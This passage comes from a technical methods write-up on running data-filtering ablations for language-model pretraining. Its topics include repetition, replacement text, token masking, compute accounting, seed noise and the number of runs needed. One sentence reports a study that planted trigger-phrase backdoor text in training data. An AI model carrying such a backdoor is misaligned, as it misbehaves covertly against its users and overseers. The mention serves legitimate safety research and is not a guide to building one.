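The 2026 constants come from models smaller than this one, so the last digit is not very reliable. But Muennighoff and colleagues tested repetition directly at about this size. Their 8.7-billion-parameter model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens. A filter would have to remove three quarters of the data to make four passes necessary.

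O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model lost 1.7 points on MMLU. Rereading 9% of the text is very unlikely to have caused a drop that large. It more likely came from losing what the removed documents contained, or from chance.

The calculation assumes that the experimenter repeats the whole retained collection evenly. Repeating a small part of it many times is much more harmful. A 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues, cited by Muennighoff and colleagues, found that repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made models significantly worse. Those repeats make up about 10% of the training tokens, which is roughly as much repetition as the strong filter requires, but concentrated on a few documents. Filling a 42-billion-token gap with, say, eleven extra copies of Wikipedia would therefore be a mistake.

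The formulas are also no longer reassuring for very aggressive filters. The strictest quality filter that Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested left 2.1% of the tokens, so matching the token count of one pass over the unfiltered text would take 48 passes over the text that remained. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their law badly underestimated the loss of models that went wrong partway through training, including some trained for 44 epochs.

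### Documents are not tokens

Repetition and compute both depend on the number of tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues report the share of documents removed. If the removed documents were twice the average length, they held 16.8% of the tokens. Filtering would then leave 416 billion distinct tokens instead of 458 billion, and training would require 1.20 passes over them.

The penalty for repetition would still be only 0.00004 nats, so the uncertainty is harmless here. It would matter more with a shorter run, where the predicted increase in loss would double to about 0.0075 nats. It would matter most when comparing two filters. A filter that removes 5% of documents may remove more text than one that removes 8%, and the experimenter could easily mistake the effect of removing more text for a difference in the filters' accuracy.

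Several groups avoid the problem by specifying how much to filter as a share of tokens. Glarou and Jaggi removed the highest-scoring documents until they had removed 20% of the collection's tokens. They chose a strict setting because the usual one, which balances the two kinds of classifier error, would have kept 15% of the medical documents. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 3% and 50% of tokens filtered. To compare classifiers, they set each one to flag exactly 20% of tokens, so that any difference between the resulting models came from which tokens the classifier flagged.

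Even a correct count of the tokens a filter removed can differ from the amount of target text it removed. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical by their token-level labels. By the same labels, 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens. Discarding whole documents therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left some medical text in the training data.

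Repeating the filtered data also repeats the target documents that the filter missed. If the filter removes half the tokens and the model trains on the rest twice, it sees each missed document twice. Replacing the removed text with new text doesn't solve this, since the filter will miss about the same share of the target documents there.

### How a replacement changes the mix

Whatever text replaces the removed data, the filtered model trains on more of it than the unfiltered model did. This can raise scores on capabilities the filter is meant to preserve, for reasons unrelated to removing the dangerous text. It can also hide real damage that filtering does to those capabilities.

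In the annealing stage of O'Brien and colleagues' study, for example, Flan, a collection of instructions and answers, made up 16.9% of the tokens. Suppose a filter removes 9.36% of the tokens, none of them from Flan, and the experimenter repeats the rest evenly to restore the total. Flan's share rises to 18.6%, which adds almost 0.9 billion tokens of practice at answering questions. If the filter lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test by a point and the extra practice raised it by a point, the experimenter would report no unintended loss of capability.

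Experiments on the mix of training text suggest that such effects are real. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports on 16 models of 400 million parameters, each trained on 8.5 billion tokens from one of four collections. Models did better on a test when the word frequencies in their training text were closer to those in the test. Random samples from the same collection had nearly identical word frequencies and gave similar scores. The collections differ in other ways too, so word frequencies may not be the cause. Still, the result suggests that replacing removed text with more text from the same source should hardly change the scores, while using text from a different source might.

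In a more direct example, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of the natural-language training text of 4.2-billion-parameter models with Python code. Replacing up to half the text did not lower the models' average score on 19 language tasks, and scores on two tasks jumped as soon as any code was included. If a filtering ablation replaced the removed text with code, those two scores would make the filter look beneficial.

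**Fresh text from the same source** changes the mix least. It has to go through the same filter, or it will bring back the kind of text the experimenter wanted to remove. If the filter removes 8.42% of the text, filling a gap of 42 billion tokens takes about 46 billion tokens of fresh text. *TBDFiltering* (2026), a study of quality filters, uses this kind of design. It trained filtered and unfiltered models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, using the highest-scoring documents for the filtered models.

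This option estimates the effect of filtering for a developer who has text to spare. O'Brien and colleagues used a smaller version of their web collection, from which another group had already removed duplicates. They could probably have used this option, since the full collection has about 3.8 trillion tokens. But by the formulas above, the results would have been almost the same as with repetition.

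**Topic-matched text** keeps the amount of text on a subject the same. When O'Brien and colleagues applied their weak filter to the annealing data, they replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same.

The keyword list had flagged 9.36% of the annealing documents, and the classifier had cleared just under half of those. After the replacement, nearly all of the 9.36% would have been cleared documents, so the filtered model was trained on about twice as much harmless biology text as the unfiltered model. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of replacing dangerous biology text with harmless biology text, rather than the effect of only removing the dangerous text.

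A developer might well prefer the swap, and it answers the objection that a filtered model does badly only because it was trained on too little text about the field. But it probably makes the filter seem less damaging to the biology knowledge the model should keep, because the extra text may make up for harmless documents that the filter removed. It may also understate the filter's effect on the target knowledge, since familiarity with a field can help a model guess answers.

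The swap also complicates the comparison between filters. The strong filter removes the cleared documents too, so models with strong filtering in annealing cannot have had this replacement. When O'Brien and colleagues kept the strong filter in pretraining and changed the annealing filter from strong to weak, MMLU rose from 43.2% to 44.8%. The rise could be due to the weak filter removing fewer documents, to the extra harmless biology that replaced the removed documents, or to chance.

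A shorter run can separate the effect of a replacement from the effect of the removal. Let $S_U$ be the unfiltered model's score on a retained test, $S_{\text{short}}$ the score of a filtered model with nothing in the gap, and $S_{\text{full}}$ the score of a filtered model with the gap filled. Then

$$S_{\text{full}} - S_U = (S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{short}}) + (S_{\text{short}} - S_U).$$

The first bracket is the performance gained from the replacement text, and the second is the performance lost by removing the original text. If a filtered model beats the unfiltered one and its entire lead comes from the first bracket, removing the text did not help. The developer could have achieved the same gain by training the unfiltered model on more of the replacement text.

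For a filter that removes little, this extra arm may need very little extra compute. A model that repeats its data has trained on all the retained text once by about 92% of the way through pretraining, provided that the software finishes one pass before it starts the next. A checkpoint saved at that point would need only its own annealing stage to become a finished shorter run.

The mix of documents in the held-out text also matters. If it still includes target documents, the filtered model's loss on it will rise because of the target effect, and the experimenter may mistake that increase for collateral damage. Glarou and Jaggi measured general loss only on held-out documents that passed the filter.

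### Masking or hiding tokens in place

Rathi and Radford kept every document in place and acted on individual tokens. Their classifier marks the tokens that belong to the target domain, in whole phrases where possible. For instance, it should mark all three words of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". They tried two treatments for the marked tokens.

With *loss masking*, the model still reads the marked tokens, but training does not reward it for predicting them. If $m_t$ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other, the training loss becomes

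$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The model is never directly trained to produce "catheter", but it still uses the word as context for the text that follows, and training adjusts how it represents the word to predict that text better. The model can learn some knowledge of the target domain this way.

*Hiding*, which Rathi and Radford call removal, prevents this by replacing each marked token with a placeholder and masking the loss on the placeholder too, so the model never sees the marked words. However, this leaves the model with less context for predicting the ordinary words around the placeholders. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, hiding had the stronger effect on the target domain.

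Both treatments keep the documents, their order and the number of steps the same, which makes them the cleanest interventions available. But they bring back the problem of the shorter run in a less obvious form. The model must still process every masked or hidden token, because later tokens depend on it. This takes as much compute as processing any other token but provides no direct training signal. Rathi and Radford trained in batches of 327,680 tokens, so masking 20% of them would remove that signal from about 65,500 positions per batch without saving any compute.

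An experimenter who compares token filtering with document filtering has to choose whether to match compute or the number of tokens each model learns from. At equal compute, a model with 20% of its 500 billion tokens masked learns from 400 billion, while a model whose removed documents have been replaced learns from all 500 billion. By the 2023 law, that difference alone would raise the masked model's loss by up to 0.009 nats. To learn from as many tokens, the masked model needs 25% more steps and compute. A paper should report both totals. Matching compute is the fairer test for a developer with a fixed budget, and matching the tokens learned from is fairer for finding out which method does less damage to what the model learns.

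### Keeping everything else the same

Apart from what replaces the removed text, the training recipe should be identical across arms. Batch size and step count should match as well as total tokens, because doubling the batch size for the same number of tokens halves the number of weight updates. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each model for 119,209 steps with batches of about 4.2 million tokens, then annealed it for 11,921 steps.

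The learning-rate schedule causes the most trouble when runs differ in length. O'Brien and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, from 0.0003 near the start of pretraining to 0.000012 at the end. If a filtered run followed the same curve and ran out of text after 458 billion tokens, it would stop at a rate of about 0.000017, which is close enough to the intended final rate. But if the filter had removed half the data, the run would stop at about 0.00016, roughly 13 times the intended final rate. The model would look much worse than it should, because a good part of the improvement in loss comes as the learning rate falls. A shorter run therefore needs its own schedule that reaches the same final rate. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto gave every run its own warm-up and decay.

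Every arm has to use the same **tokenizer**, the program that splits text into tokens, because loss is averaged per token and isn't comparable if one arm splits words into smaller pieces. An experimenter who replaces hidden tokens with a placeholder should add it to every arm's vocabulary, even though the unfiltered model will never use it.

**Data order** can only be approximately equal when documents are deleted or replaced. Training software usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into fixed lengths, which were 2,048 tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study. Deleting one document shifts all the text after it, so from then on the two models see different batches. Putting a replacement of similar length in each gap reduces this shift, and masking avoids it entirely. *Hubble* (2025), which trained paired models to study memorisation, started with a shared collection in a fixed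 random order and inserted extra text for one model in each pair. It also made the 100-billion-token version the first part of the 500-billion-token version, so that runs of different lengths share as much text as possible.

**Other settings**, such as the peak learning rate and weight decay (a constant pull of the parameters towards zero), should normally be the same in every arm. Rathi and Radford tuned these once for each model size. The exception is heavy repetition. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty for repeated data by about 70%, but made models worse when no data was repeated, so any single value would favour one arm. If a filter makes a model repeat its data many times, the experimenter should tune weight decay separately for each arm and also report the untuned comparison. Separate tuning is unnecessary when the model makes only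 1.09 passes through its data.

### Counting FLOPs

Two models with the same number of parameters, trained for the same number of steps at the same batch size, use the same training compute by any method of counting. The method matters when the arms differ in training length or when we compare different studies.

For example, O'Brien and colleagues' run has two compute totals. The standard estimate of $6PD$, with $2PD$ for the forward pass and $4PD$ for the backward pass, gives 2.26 × 10²² FLOPs. (Their appendix gives the backward pass as $2PD$, but this looks like a slip, since the total would then be $4PD$.) They measured about $8.32PD$, or 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs.

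Most of the difference comes from activation checkpointing. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory. Activation checkpointing discards most of them and recomputes them when they are needed. This adds almost a second forward pass, which brings the total to about $8PD$. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the rest to other factors, which probably include the attention calculation that the standard estimate leaves out.

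The extra computation doesn't change what the model learns. A team with enough memory to skip the recomputation could train an identical model with about 24% fewer FLOPs. So $6PD$ is the right figure for matching arms and comparing studies, while the measured total is right for booking hardware. Dividing the measured 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs by the 558 trillion operations per second that each of their GPUs achieved gives the 15,600 GPU-hours that a run took. Using the measured total for one arm and the estimate for another would be a serious error, because identical runs would appear to differ in compute by 39%.

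Filtering also uses compute. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that applying the classifier to both the pretraining and annealing data brought their filtering total to 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is 0.83% of measured training compute, or 1.2% of the standard $6PD$ estimate. About half of that went to generating synthetic documents with a language model, and about a quarter to running the classifier over the pretraining data. Using the classifier only on the annealing data reduced filtering to 0.61% of measured training compute.

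The filter's FLOP count understates how much GPU time it took. The full filtering run used 80 H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the GPU-hours for one training run. The GPUs probably ran well below capacity for much of that time, because the keyword search runs on CPUs and a small classifier may not keep a large GPU busy. A team that pays for GPUs by the hour should budget by GPU-hours rather than FLOPs.

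An ablation meant to measure what models learn from the text should not count the compute used to run the filter when matching compute, because it doesn't affect what either model learns. A developer deciding whether filtering is worth the money should count it, though it makes little difference at this size. If the unfiltered model had been trained with 0.83% more compute, the 2023 law predicts its loss would have been about 0.0003 nats lower.

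Building a filter can take more compute than training a small model. Preparing the labels and synthetic documents and training the classifier took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, 1.5 times the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. In an experiment with models of several sizes, adding this compute to each filtered arm would make the overhead of filtering look very large for the smallest models and tiny for the largest. The experimenter builds the filter only once, so it makes more sense to report that compute separately.

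### What to hold equal

The right match depends on the question. In every row below, the arms should also share the same model size, tokenizer and batch size.

| Question | What goes in the gap | Hold equal | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the removed documents teach, including general practice? | Nothing (a shorter run) | Retained text; final learning rate | Steps and compute |
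| What does filtering do if there is no spare text? | Retained text, repeated evenly | Steps, schedule and compute | Number of passes through the retained text |
| What does filtering do if there is text to spare? | Fresh text from the same sources, after the same filter | Steps, schedule and compute; one pass through the data; mix of sources | Amount of distinct retained text |
| What does dangerous text teach that harmless text from the same field does not? | Harmless documents from the field | Steps, schedule and compute; total text from the field | Amount of harmless text from the field |
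| What does a model gain from learning to predict target tokens? | Nothing (masked in place) | Documents, order, steps and compute | Number of tokens that teach |
| Which of two filters is more accurate? | The same kind of replacement for both | Steps, schedule and compute; share of tokens removed | Which tokens each filter removes |
| Is filtering worth its cost? | Whatever the developer would really use | Total compute, including the filter's | Compute left for training |

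## Deciding how many runs are needed

Two models trained on the same text with the same recipe still get slightly different scores, because training is partly random. If a filtered model scores two points below an unfiltered one, the experimenter needs to know how often two unfiltered models would differ by that much. Estimating this requires repeated training runs, which are the most expensive part of the experiment.

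### Where the noise comes from

A seed fixes a model's random initial weights and the order of its training text. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. The standard deviation of their final scores was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, 0.39 on PIQA and 0.87 on ARC-Challenge, a test of 1,165 school science questions.

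Varying the data order as well as the initial weights seems to add little to the spread in loss between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models in three sets of five runs. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 nats when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105, though standard deviations from five runs are rough.

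There may be no set of initial weights that does well regardless of data order. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trained all ninety new combinations of the initial weights and data orders from ten seeds. A seed's original result did not predict how its weights would do with another order, or how its order would do with other weights. The study measured how well models generalised after fine-tuning, so this result may not hold for ordinary test scores.

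This is awkward for filtering, because deleting documents changes the data order even when both arms use the same seed. Sharing a seed can still help. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of a 3-billion-parameter baseline varied by 0.5 points between seeds, but the difference between arms with the same seed varied by only 0.2. However, those arms used the same main training text and differed in a short stage before it. Experimenters should share seeds across arms, since this takes no extra compute, but shouldn't count on it to reduce the number of runs they need.

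Some runs also go wrong. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs were very consistent, but two of the ten at 410 million had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low scores. If a fifth of runs fail like this, a pair of models has a 36% chance of including at least one failed run. The experimenter can see a spike in the training log and repeat the run, but has to fix the rule for repeating runs beforehand and apply it to every arm.

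The choice of checkpoint adds more noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of training at 1 billion parameters. Picking the best checkpoint for each arm would therefore reward luck. It is better to fix the step in advance or average the last few checkpoints. In the paper's experiments, averaging made small models better predictors of large ones.

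Heineman and colleagues also trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, half with different initial weights and half with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). The late checkpoints of a single run can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy, but not the exact seed noise. They probably understate that noise when the learning rate falls to zero, as in O'Brien and colleagues' annealing, because the last few checkpoints are then almost the same model.

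Finally, a test has a finite number of questions, so a model's score has sampling error. If the model gets a share $p$ of $N$ questions right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which describes how much the score would vary across sets of similar questions.

In a random-removal control, the random choice of which documents to remove adds another source of noise. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* repeated a random selection of training documents with the training seed held fixed and found a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points, about as large as the noise from training seeds. Repeated runs of this control should each remove a different random set of documents.

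### Why the usual error bars are too narrow

Suppose an experimenter trains $n$ models per arm, attacks each one $k$ times and tests them all on the same $N$ questions. The variance of the measured difference between two arms is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{attack}}^2}{nk} + \frac{\tau^2}{N}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs, $\sigma_{\text{attack}}$ is the standard deviation between repeated attacks on one model, and $\tau$ describes how much the filter's effect varies from question to question. With one model per arm, the first term stays at $2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ no matter how many attacks or questions the experimenter adds.

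O'Brien and colleagues repeated each prompt-based attack three times and fine-tuned each model four times, then plotted the mean and standard deviation. Their error bars come from the second term. Each model's repeats start from the same pretrained weights, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

An error bar computed only from repeated fine-tuning can leave out most of the variation in the outcome. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* reports an experiment that fine-tuned each of several pretrained models many times with different seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variation.

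Error bars over questions do somewhat better, because they cover the third term and any luck that affects answers one at a time. Such luck is common. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement of only about 0.5 between the answers of models with different seeds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But these error bars don't cover luck that affects many answers together, such as a loss spike that makes the whole model worse.

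The size of one kind of noise is a poor guide to the size of the other. In Madaan and colleagues' models, the standard error over questions was about 1.0 point on PIQA and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge, well above the seed noise. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar over questions.

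### What one run per arm can establish

O'Brien and colleagues' results show how much this matters. On their 868 multiple-choice WMDP-Bio questions, the unfiltered model got 373 right and the strongly filtered one 307. That is the 7.6-point drop. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.7 and 1.6 points, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.7^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 2.3 \text{ points},$$

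and the drop is a little over three standard errors.

This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Since they answered the same ones, a more precise method uses only the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. If $b$ questions went to the unfiltered model alone and $c$ to the filtered model alone, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

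With invented counts of $b = 170$ and $c = 104$, the standard error is 1.9 points, and the drop would be four standard errors. The models are public, so anyone can count the real values.

Scoring adds some uncertainty. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two models score 43.20% and 34.68% on the same questions, so the drop there is 8.5 points.

The filter's effect on WMDP-Bio is almost certainly real, even with one training run per arm. If WMDP-Bio scores vary between runs about as much as ARC-Challenge scores did for Madaan and colleagues, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the observed drop is six times that. Models pretrained with the weaker filters also scored well below the unfiltered model, so a single bad run can't explain the result.

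LAMBADA is a different story. The scores on this test of guessing a passage's last word were:

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47.08% |
| Strong | Strong | 47.29% |
| Strong | Weak | 54.05% |
| Weak | Weak | 51.81% |
| Weak | Strong | 48.86% |

LAMBADA has 5,153 test passages, so the standard error of the difference between two arms' scores is about 1 point. The filtered arms differ by up to 6.8 points, far more than the choice of test passages can explain. Either the filters changed something LAMBADA measures, or the training runs differed by chance.

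EleutherAI published one pretrained checkpoint for each pretraining filter, so the four filtered arms appear to be four annealing runs on two pretrained models. The highest and lowest scores among the filtered arms both come from the strongly filtered model, so the difference between them must have arisen during annealing.

The two arms with the weak annealing filter did best, which fits the idea that the annealing text made the difference. But if the four scores had fallen in random order, the top two would have shared an annealing filter one time in three. LAMBADA can also be noisy. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the LAMBADA gap between two 3-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation across checkpoints of 0.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the training text. For HellaSwag, it was at most 0.4. At 160 million parameters, *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training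 Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) reported a LAMBADA perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 405, plus or minus 46 over three seeds. With one run per arm, nobody can tell whether the filter or the seed caused the gap between arms.

All four filtered arms also beat the unfiltered model on LAMBADA. Every comparison uses the same unfiltered run, so the four results are not independent evidence that filtering helps. If that run scored low by chance, all four filtered arms would look good.

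### How many runs an effect needs

The number of runs depends on the seed noise and on the smallest effect the experimenter cares about. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the smallest effect of interest. The number of runs per arm is about

$$n = \frac{2(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they are 1.96 and 0.84, so the formula becomes $n \approx 15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs.

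For example, suppose the experimenter wants to detect a 1-point loss on ARC-Challenge, and $\sigma$ is 0.87. The formula gives $15.7 \times 0.87^2 / 1^2 = 11.9$ runs per arm. The experimenter also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs, which raises the requirement to 13. The table below includes this correction. Its last row assumes that all the spread in O'Brien and colleagues' LAMBADA scores was luck, which is probably too pessimistic.

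| Test | Seed noise (points) | Runs per arm to detect 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.39 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.87 | 49 | 13 | 5 |
| LAMBADA (worst case) | 3.0 | about 570 | about 140 | 37 |

The target effect is usually large enough to measure with few runs. Developers need more runs to measure any unintended loss in other capabilities, because they hope to show that it is a point or less.

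*ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web pages, is a good template for a small study. It trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two collections. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, and the worst run on the better collection beat the best run on the other. Because the averages differed by more than three standard deviations, three runs on each collection would probably have been enough. The paper's main comparison used single runs and overstated the gap by about a seventh.

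When the effect is very large, repeated runs add little. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used 72 runs to check gains of about 5 points, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.49.

An experimenter who borrows $\sigma$ from another study should check it. Three runs give only a rough estimate, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be half or six times the estimated value. Pooling the within-arm spread across all arms gives a better estimate, provided that filtering doesn't change how noisy training is.

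The unfiltered arm should have more runs than any filtered arm, because every comparison depends on it. With $k$ filtered arms, the most efficient split gives the unfiltered arm about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many runs as each filtered arm. O'Brien and colleagues had four main filtered arms, so this split would give their unfiltered arm about twice as many runs as each of those.

### Showing that a cost is small

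A paper may find no significant drop in retained knowledge because it had too few runs to detect one, so the result does not show that filtering caused no drop. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model lost 1.7 points on MMLU. If the seed noise on MMLU is 0.5 points, the 95% interval for the true loss runs from about 0.3 to 3.1 points. If it is 0.87, as for ARC-Challenge, the interval runs from a gain of 0.7 to a loss of 4.1. The difference would then not be statistically significant, but a 4-point loss would still be plausible.

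In equivalence testing, the experimenter first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test assumes that the true difference is larger than $\Delta$ in one direction or the other unless the data rule out both possibilities. The experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. A noisy experiment produces a wide interval, so it fails the test.

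With a margin of 1 point and seed noise of 0.87, an experimenter needs about 14 runs per arm for an 80% chance of passing the test, assuming the filter doesn't lower the score at all. If the filter actually lowers the score by half a point, the number rises to nearly 40.

Maiwald and colleagues used this method for their protein models. They set a margin of 0.02 nats and compared losses on 3,000 non-viral proteins. The losses changed by at most 0.008 nats, and the test ruled out a difference larger than the margin (p < 3 × 10⁻¹²).

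That p-value is tiny because the test used many proteins, but Maiwald and colleagues trained only one seed per model, as they acknowledge in their limitations. Their test shows that these particular models perform almost equally on non-viral proteins. To conclude the same about filtering in general, they would need seed noise below about 0.005 nats. With more noise, a 90% interval around a difference of 0.008 would extend past the margin.

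The study's results across model sizes give some reason to think the noise was that low. The change stayed within 0.008 nats at all five sizes. If the seed noise had been 0.008 nats, as it was in the 300-million-parameter language models, all five differences would have been that small only about 3% of the time. The conclusion is probably right, but the agreement between sizes is better evidence for it than the p-value.

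The margin also has to suit the model. A margin of 0.02 nats would be far too large for O'Brien and colleagues' language models, because by Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 law, training on 38% less text would raise the loss by that amount. A margin for language models should be several times smaller, or the experimenter could set it in terms of extra training compute.

### Spending a fixed budget

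O'Brien and colleagues' $476,000 contract shows why so few studies repeat their runs. At the $4 per H100-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, a run of 15,600 GPU-hours costs about $63,000, so the contract would pay for seven. The released models needed roughly 68,000 GPU-hours, so the actual price may have been closer to $7 an hour, unless the contract also paid for test runs. Even at $4 an hour, thirteen runs in each of two arms would cost $1.6 million.

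Halving a model's size cuts the training compute to a quarter if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. The table compares three ways to use about 31,000 GPU-hours, the compute needed for one pair of full-size runs.

| Design | Pairs of models | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large pair | 1 pair at 6.9 billion parameters | Closest to the models of interest | No estimate of seed noise |
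| Many small seeds | 64 pairs at 0.86 billion | Very precise | No evidence about larger models |
| Size ladder | 2 pairs at 3.4 billion, 4 at 1.7 billion, 8 at 0.86 billion and 16 at 0.43 billion | Measures both the noise and the trend | Stops at half the size |

One pair of large runs is a reasonable choice if the only question is whether a filter has a large effect on its target at that size, but it is a poor way to measure a small unwanted side effect.

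Training many small models with different seeds can measure such a drop in performance very precisely, but perhaps at the wrong model size. The target effect may not show up in small models at all. The noise may also change with size, and sometimes get worse. The outliers that van der Wal and colleagues found were all at their largest model size.

For most teams, the size ladder is the best use of the money. Most of its runs are small and therefore cheap, and the scatter of the larger models around the trend gives some idea of their noise. The ladder can also reveal a failed run, because its result would fall far from the curve. With only one run per size, though, the experimenter can't easily tell whether the scatter comes from noise or from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. Roland and colleagues ran three seeds per method on 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, which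 let them put confidence intervals on those results.

### Repeating only the last stage

A cheaper option is to start several annealing runs from the same pretrained model. Each run takes about 1,400 GPU-hours, or about $5,700 at $4 per GPU-hour.

This would be a good way to settle the LAMBADA question. Starting from the model pretrained on strongly filtered data, the experimenter could run annealing five times with the strong filter and five times with the weak one, changing the data order each time. All ten runs would take less compute than one full run, and would very probably be enough to detect a 6.8-point gap, even if the noise is as high as 3 points.

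*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) estimated noise the same way, by taking a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% of the way through training and finishing the training three times, each time on different text. Across the three runs, MMLU scores ranged only from 36.1% to 36.3%, while scores on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%.

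These figures understate the full seed noise because all three models shared the first 90% of their training. If the pretrained model happened to turn out worse than usual, every run that starts from it is affected. Filtering only the last stage also can't show the effect of filtering from the beginning, since the model has already learned from the unfiltered text.

### Running several experiments at once

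An experimenter can also fit several experiments into one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, changed 1.8% of the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to run ten experiments at once. One added facts about fictional people and things, another added test questions, and another planted text that made the model misbehave when given a trigger phrase. Five of the ten repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the main findings. The model's overall performance hardly changed. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained versions with up to 2.7 billion parameters.

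One experiment could affect the results of another. To check for this, Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training an existing checkpoint on the data for individual experiments and tested whether this changed the results of the others. They found negligible interactions among their ten experiments.

A filtering ablation could use the same idea by dividing the target domain into two groups of topics, A and B. One model trains without A, and the other trains without B. If $A_1$ is the first model's score on topic A, and so on, the average target effect is

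$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_2 - A_1) + (B_1 - B_2)\big].$$

Each model serves as the unfiltered arm for the topics filtered out of the other. If the first model happens to be slightly worse at everything, $A_1$ and $B_1$ fall equally, and the drop cancels out.

The design works only if the topics are fairly separate. If text about B teaches the model something about A, the experiment would understate the effect of removing both. Dangerous biology is probably a harder case than Bordt and Pawelczyk's, because its topics share so much vocabulary and background. The design also can't measure how much filtering harms other capabilities, because neither model trains on all the data.

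### Detachable modules

Roland and colleagues' method produces a model from which the developer can remove knowledge after training. They call it GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A standard language model has many layers, each with a block of parameters called an MLP. GRAM adds several smaller MLPs to each layer, one for each target domain. The output of the combined block is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

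where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the added modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main MLP is always on.

When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module is on and every training step updates it. These steps update the rest of the model only some of the time (half the time in the 800-million-parameter experiments), so most of the virology knowledge goes into the module. When the model trains on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer deletes the virology module to get a model that performs much like one trained without virology text.

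In the experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separately trained filtered models. For one withheld story topic, the compute ratio was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, where 1 would match the unfiltered model. For general stories, the ratios were 0.94 and 0.96. One GRAM run replaced five filtered runs because the researchers could turn on any one of its four modules or leave them all off.

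This makes GRAM useful for screening. A team could use one run to see which of several domains a model can lose with little damage to its other capabilities, then train properly filtered models for the most promising ones. All the versions come from the same run, so comparisons between them contain less seed noise, but a single run doesn't show how much the result would vary with another seed.

GRAM is less suitable for measuring a small collateral loss in general performance, because its own effect on general performance, the difference between 0.94 and 0.96, may be as large as that loss. The main part of the model also learns directly from some target text, which a perfect filter would prevent.

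GRAM can instead overestimate the effect of a filter that misses some documents. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM removed target knowledge far better than filtering did when only part of the target text had labels. That is an advantage for a developer who wants to use GRAM itself, but not for an experimenter who wants to predict what the filter would do.

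## Measuring what was lost and what was kept

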